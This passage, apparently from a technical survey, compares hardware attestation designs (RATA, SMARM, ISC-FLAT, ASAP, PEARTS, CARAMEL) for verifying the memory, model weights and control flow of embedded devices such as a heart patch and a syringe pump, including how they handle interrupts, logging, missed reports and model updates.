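De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues designed RATA to detect changes made between checks without constant hashing. It adds a small circuit to VRASED that detects writes to the attested memory and keeps a record that software cannot change. The record is part of the attested memory, so the device's keyed hash covers it.

One version records the time of the last write, which requires a secure clock synchronised with the verifier. The other uses the verifier's nonces instead. After a write, the circuit waits for the next genuine request and stores its nonce. If nothing has changed since the last request, it keeps the old one. For the heart patch, three daily checks might look like this:

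| Request | Since the previous request | Nonce in the record | What the server learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, *n*₁ | The patch restarted | *n*₁ | The memory is correct now |
| Tuesday, *n*₂ | No writes | *n*₁ | The memory has not changed since Monday's check |
| Wednesday, *n*₃ | Malware altered the weights and restored them | *n*₃ | Something wrote to the memory after Tuesday's check |

On Wednesday, the weights are correct again, but the new nonce reveals the attack. It does not show exactly when the attack happened, so the server should treat every result since Tuesday's check as untrusted.

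The device must authenticate each request. Otherwise, malware could send the nonce *n*₁ again after its attack and make the record look unchanged. Each nonce must also be new.

The version without a clock adds 57 lookup tables and 27 registers to VRASED, and the version with a clock adds 13 lookup tables and 4 registers. Neither slows the device down, and both can make later checks faster. Once the server has verified the whole memory, the device only needs to authenticate the 32-byte record until something changes. On the MSP430, this is about ten times faster than measuring 4 KB, and the advantage grows with the size of the memory. A restart counts as a change, so the device then needs another full measurement.

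RATA covers program memory, which includes the weights if they are stored next to the code. It doesn't cover working memory, where the program constantly changes its data. Malware could still alter a decision threshold there, or the address from which the inference library reads its model.

### Watching weights that an accelerator uses

Weights are well suited to RATA's approach because they should not change between loading and the next update. But De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues tested it only on the MSP430, and their rule for detecting a change would not work on a chip with an NPU:

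Mod(*R*) = (W_en ∧ D_addr ∈ *R*) ∨ (DMA_en ∧ DMA_addr ∈ *R*)

Under this rule, region *R* counts as changed if the CPU writes to an address in it or a DMA controller accesses one. DMA_en does not distinguish reads from writes. An NPU reads its weights through DMA, so every inference would count as a change.

An adapted circuit would need a separate signal for DMA writes. It would also have to detect writes from every component that can access the weights, including the GPU, camera and network hardware. On a board with shared memory, the natural place for the circuit is the memory controller, because all these writes pass through it. A write may stay in a cache before reaching the controller, so trusted software would have to flush the caches before each report. A GPU with its own memory would need another circuit.

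Even a complete record of writes would miss two kinds of attack. Malware could leave the watched weights alone and give the accelerator the address of another copy, so the evidence must also cover the commands and address tables that the accelerator uses. A Rowhammer attack changes bits without writing to their addresses, so the device would still need an occasional full hash to detect such changes.

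A manufacturer that cannot change the chip could have a trusted hypervisor make the weights read-only after loading. The hypervisor could also count authorised loads and include the count in its signed reports. This method blocks changes instead of recording them, and it needs the same control over DMA and the accelerator's addresses as isolation.

### Why measurements block interrupts

VRASED does not allow interrupts during a measurement, because malware could use them to move altered data and avoid detection. Carpent and colleagues write that measuring 10 KB on an 8 MHz chip takes 7 seconds. That is far too long for a device that has to respond to a sensor.

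One solution is to schedule measurements around urgent work. ERASMUS can also let the device abort a measurement and try again later in a longer time window. However, malware could abort every measurement, or falsely report that urgent work had interrupted it. The server would need other information to judge whether each abort was justified.

SMARM, an earlier design that De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues describe, measures memory in blocks in a secret random order and allows interrupts between them. Suppose malware fits in one of *n* blocks and moves to a random block after each measurement. It escapes a full round with probability (1 − 1/*n*)ⁿ, or about 37% for large *n*, and escapes ten rounds with probability of about 0.005%. However, malware can still avoid detection by leaving before the check starts. Repeated rounds also take more time and energy.

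RATA reduces the delay more directly, because checking its 32-byte record covers the whole memory and takes no longer than checking one block in SMARM.

### Recording and proving runs with interrupts

Interrupts also undermine control-flow logs. When an interrupt arrives, the processor saves the address where the program should resume. *ISC-FLAT* (Joia Neto and De Oliveira Nunes, 2023) shows that a malicious interrupt routine can change this address from, say, 0x400 to 0x500. The program then skips the instructions in between, and if none of them is a branch, the log looks normal.

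ISC-FLAT prevents this by sending every interrupt through a dispatcher in the Secure World. The dispatcher pauses the log, locks the program's stack and runs the ordinary interrupt routine. When the routine ends, the dispatcher checks that the program resumes in the right place. The routine does not have to be trustworthy. If it never returns control, the device produces no signed report.

On a Cortex-M33 at 110 MHz, the dispatcher delayed the start of an interrupt routine by 74 clock cycles, or about 0.7 microseconds. At low interrupt rates, recording the control flow made three test programs 4.5% to 19.3% slower and raised energy use by 2.4% to 9.1%. The dispatcher added less than 0.1 percentage points to the slowdown at up to 1,000 interrupts per second, and 5.1 to 6.4 points at 70,000. Most of the slowdown at low interrupt rates therefore comes from recording the control flow.

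Proofs of execution have a similar problem. *ASAP* (Caulfield, Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes, 2022) describes a syringe pump that starts an injection, sets a timer, sleeps and stops when the timer goes off. APEX would reject this run because of the timer interrupt. The pump could count down on its CPU instead, but this would waste power, and the pump would not respond to a patient pressing the cancel button.

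ASAP changes APEX to accept interrupts whose routines are part of the attested code. A jump anywhere else invalidates the proof. The circuit also detects changes to the table that lists where each routine starts, and the proof covers this table. ASAP adds no running time, and its circuit needs 24 fewer lookup tables than APEX. On the heart patch, the attested code could include the routine for the heart-sample timer. A radio interrupt would still invalidate the proof unless the developers also included the radio routine, which would enlarge the attested code.

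PEARTS, which Joia Neto and colleagues designed for chips with TrustZone-M, lets other software run during a proof. It works with an unmodified copy of FreeRTOS, an operating system that switches between tasks to meet their deadlines. FreeRTOS schedules a small placeholder task, which calls the Secure World to run the attested function. Whenever another task takes over, the Secure World blocks access to the function's code, data and peripherals. It controls DMA channels throughout the proof.

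The signed report includes the time of each interruption, because malware could do harm just by delaying the function. If another task needs a peripheral that the function is using, PEARTS records the conflict and gives the task access so that urgent work can continue. The verifier can then reject the proof.

| Design | Evidence | Permitted interrupts | Hardware | Added running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
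| ISC-FLAT | Control-flow log | Any | TrustZone-M | Less than 0.1 to 6.4 percentage points, on top of recording |
| ASAP | Proof of execution | Those with routines in the attested code | Modified chip | None |
| PEARTS | Proof of execution | Any, with their times recorded | TrustZone-M | 10.6% to 19.8% with one task |

PEARTS looks like the best fit for neural inference on an existing microcontroller, although Joia Neto and colleagues don't report testing it with a neural network. VECODI disables interrupts for the whole run, which takes about 1,162 milliseconds with its test classifier. PEARTS would add roughly 120 to 230 milliseconds to a run of that length, but the device could keep responding to its sensors.

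The log could outgrow the 2.4 KB that PEARTS reserves for reports. The test programs' reports were only 84 to 244 bytes, but with 1,000 interruptions per second, an inference of more than a second would need over 1,100 entries, or at least 4.4 KB at four bytes each. The developers would have to reserve more memory or summarise the routine interruptions.

None of these designs covers an accelerator. On a GPU, the slowdown from tracing is a greater obstacle to real-time work than the interrupts.

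### Sending logs while the program runs

Whenever TRACES sends a log, it stops the ordinary software until the verifier replies. ACFA, an earlier design that requires a modified chip, does the same. *Boosting Device Utilization in Control Flow Auditing* (Lengert, Caulfield and De Oliveira Nunes, 2026) presents CARAMEL, which removes much of this waiting.

CARAMEL divides the log memory into two halves. When the program fills the first half, the root of trust authenticates it and sends it through a dedicated serial port that ordinary software can't control. Meanwhile, the program keeps running and fills the second half. Once the verifier accepts the first half, the device can reuse it. If the second half fills up before the verifier replies, the program has to wait.

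Lengert and colleagues tested four sensor and control programs on a modified MSP430, over a network with a round trip of 100 milliseconds. The table shows how much longer the programs ran than when the device sent logs without waiting for a reply.

| Design | Log memory | Increase in running time |
|---|---|---|
| ACFA | 2 KB | 48.9% to 70.9% |
| CARAMEL | 2 KB | 24.8% to 41.3% |
| CARAMEL | 4 KB | 15.5% to 22.6% |

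The additional circuits are small. CARAMEL adds 541 lookup tables (4.5%) and 283 registers (17.2%) to the unmodified microcontroller.

Two buffers hide a delay but do not speed up the connection. At 115,200 bits per second, sending 1 KB takes about 89 milliseconds, and the reply takes another 100. The device can therefore send at most about 5.4 KB per second, not counting the time for cryptography. At four bytes per branch, this is about 1,350 branches per second. A neural network's inner loops would fill both buffers almost immediately unless the device compressed the log heavily.

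### When a report fails or never arrives

Ordinary attestation cannot force a compromised device to answer. Ammar and colleagues reserve the term "runtime auditing" for designs that ensure the evidence eventually reaches the verifier, so that it can find the cause of an attack and respond. In TRACES, by Caulfield and colleagues, the Secure World resends each report until it receives an authenticated reply. CARAMEL also waits when its memory is full.

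This rule prevents malware from hiding its log, but it also halts the device when the connection is lost, so anyone who can jam the radio can stop the device. A syringe pump that stops halfway through a dose or a robot that halts in traffic could injure somebody.

A server can stop trusting a device's results without stopping the device. If a report from the patch is missing, the server can mark the results as unverified while the patch continues to monitor the heart. If a report arrives with the wrong hash, the server should stop relying on the results, alert the clinic and reinstall the genuine model. A robot could slow down and switch to a simpler obstacle sensor before it stops somewhere safe. The root of trust should control these responses, because malware could block them if ordinary software were in control. It must also authenticate the verifier's commands, or an attacker could forge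 one to shut the device down.

Self-measurement makes it easier to tell why a connection was lost. If the patch was offline for six hours, the server can collect the stored records afterwards. A complete set of correct records suggests a network failure, while missing records suggest interference or a fault on the device.

The server also needs to allow a sensible number of missed reports before raising an alarm. Suppose each patch reports every five minutes and 1% of reports are lost at random. The chance of losing three given reports in a row is one in a million, so this would happen to one patch about once every ten years. If three missed reports in a row triggered an alarm, the hospital would still get about three false alarms a day from 10,000 patches. Real outages often last longer than 15 minutes, so the actual number would probably be much higher.

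### Updating the model

A manufacturer could prevent changes to program memory by making it permanently read-only, but then it could not correct the model remotely. If the device allows updates, the verifier has to distinguish them from attacks.

RATA records that memory has changed but not who changed it. If malware altered the weights just before an update, the record would look the same as if only the update had occurred. The server can limit this uncertainty by requesting checks immediately before and after the update. The second report must contain the new model's hash, and that report's nonce becomes the new starting point. Any result the patch produced between the two checks should count as unverified.

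Carpent and colleagues also recommend an immediate check before or after an update, because ERASMUS's latest stored measurement may be too old. The server then has to compare each stored record with the model the patch was supposed to have at that time. A record with the old model's hash is suspicious only if it was made after the update.

A device with enough memory can load the new model into a second area while the old one keeps running. The root of trust checks the new copy, blocks further writes to it and switches models between two inferences. The robot can keep detecting obstacles during the update. Each signed result should identify the model that produced it. On an accelerator, the switch must also change the address from which the hardware reads its weights, so trusted software has to control that address. If the check fails, the device can keep using the old model unless the manufacturer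 has withdrawn that model for safety reasons.
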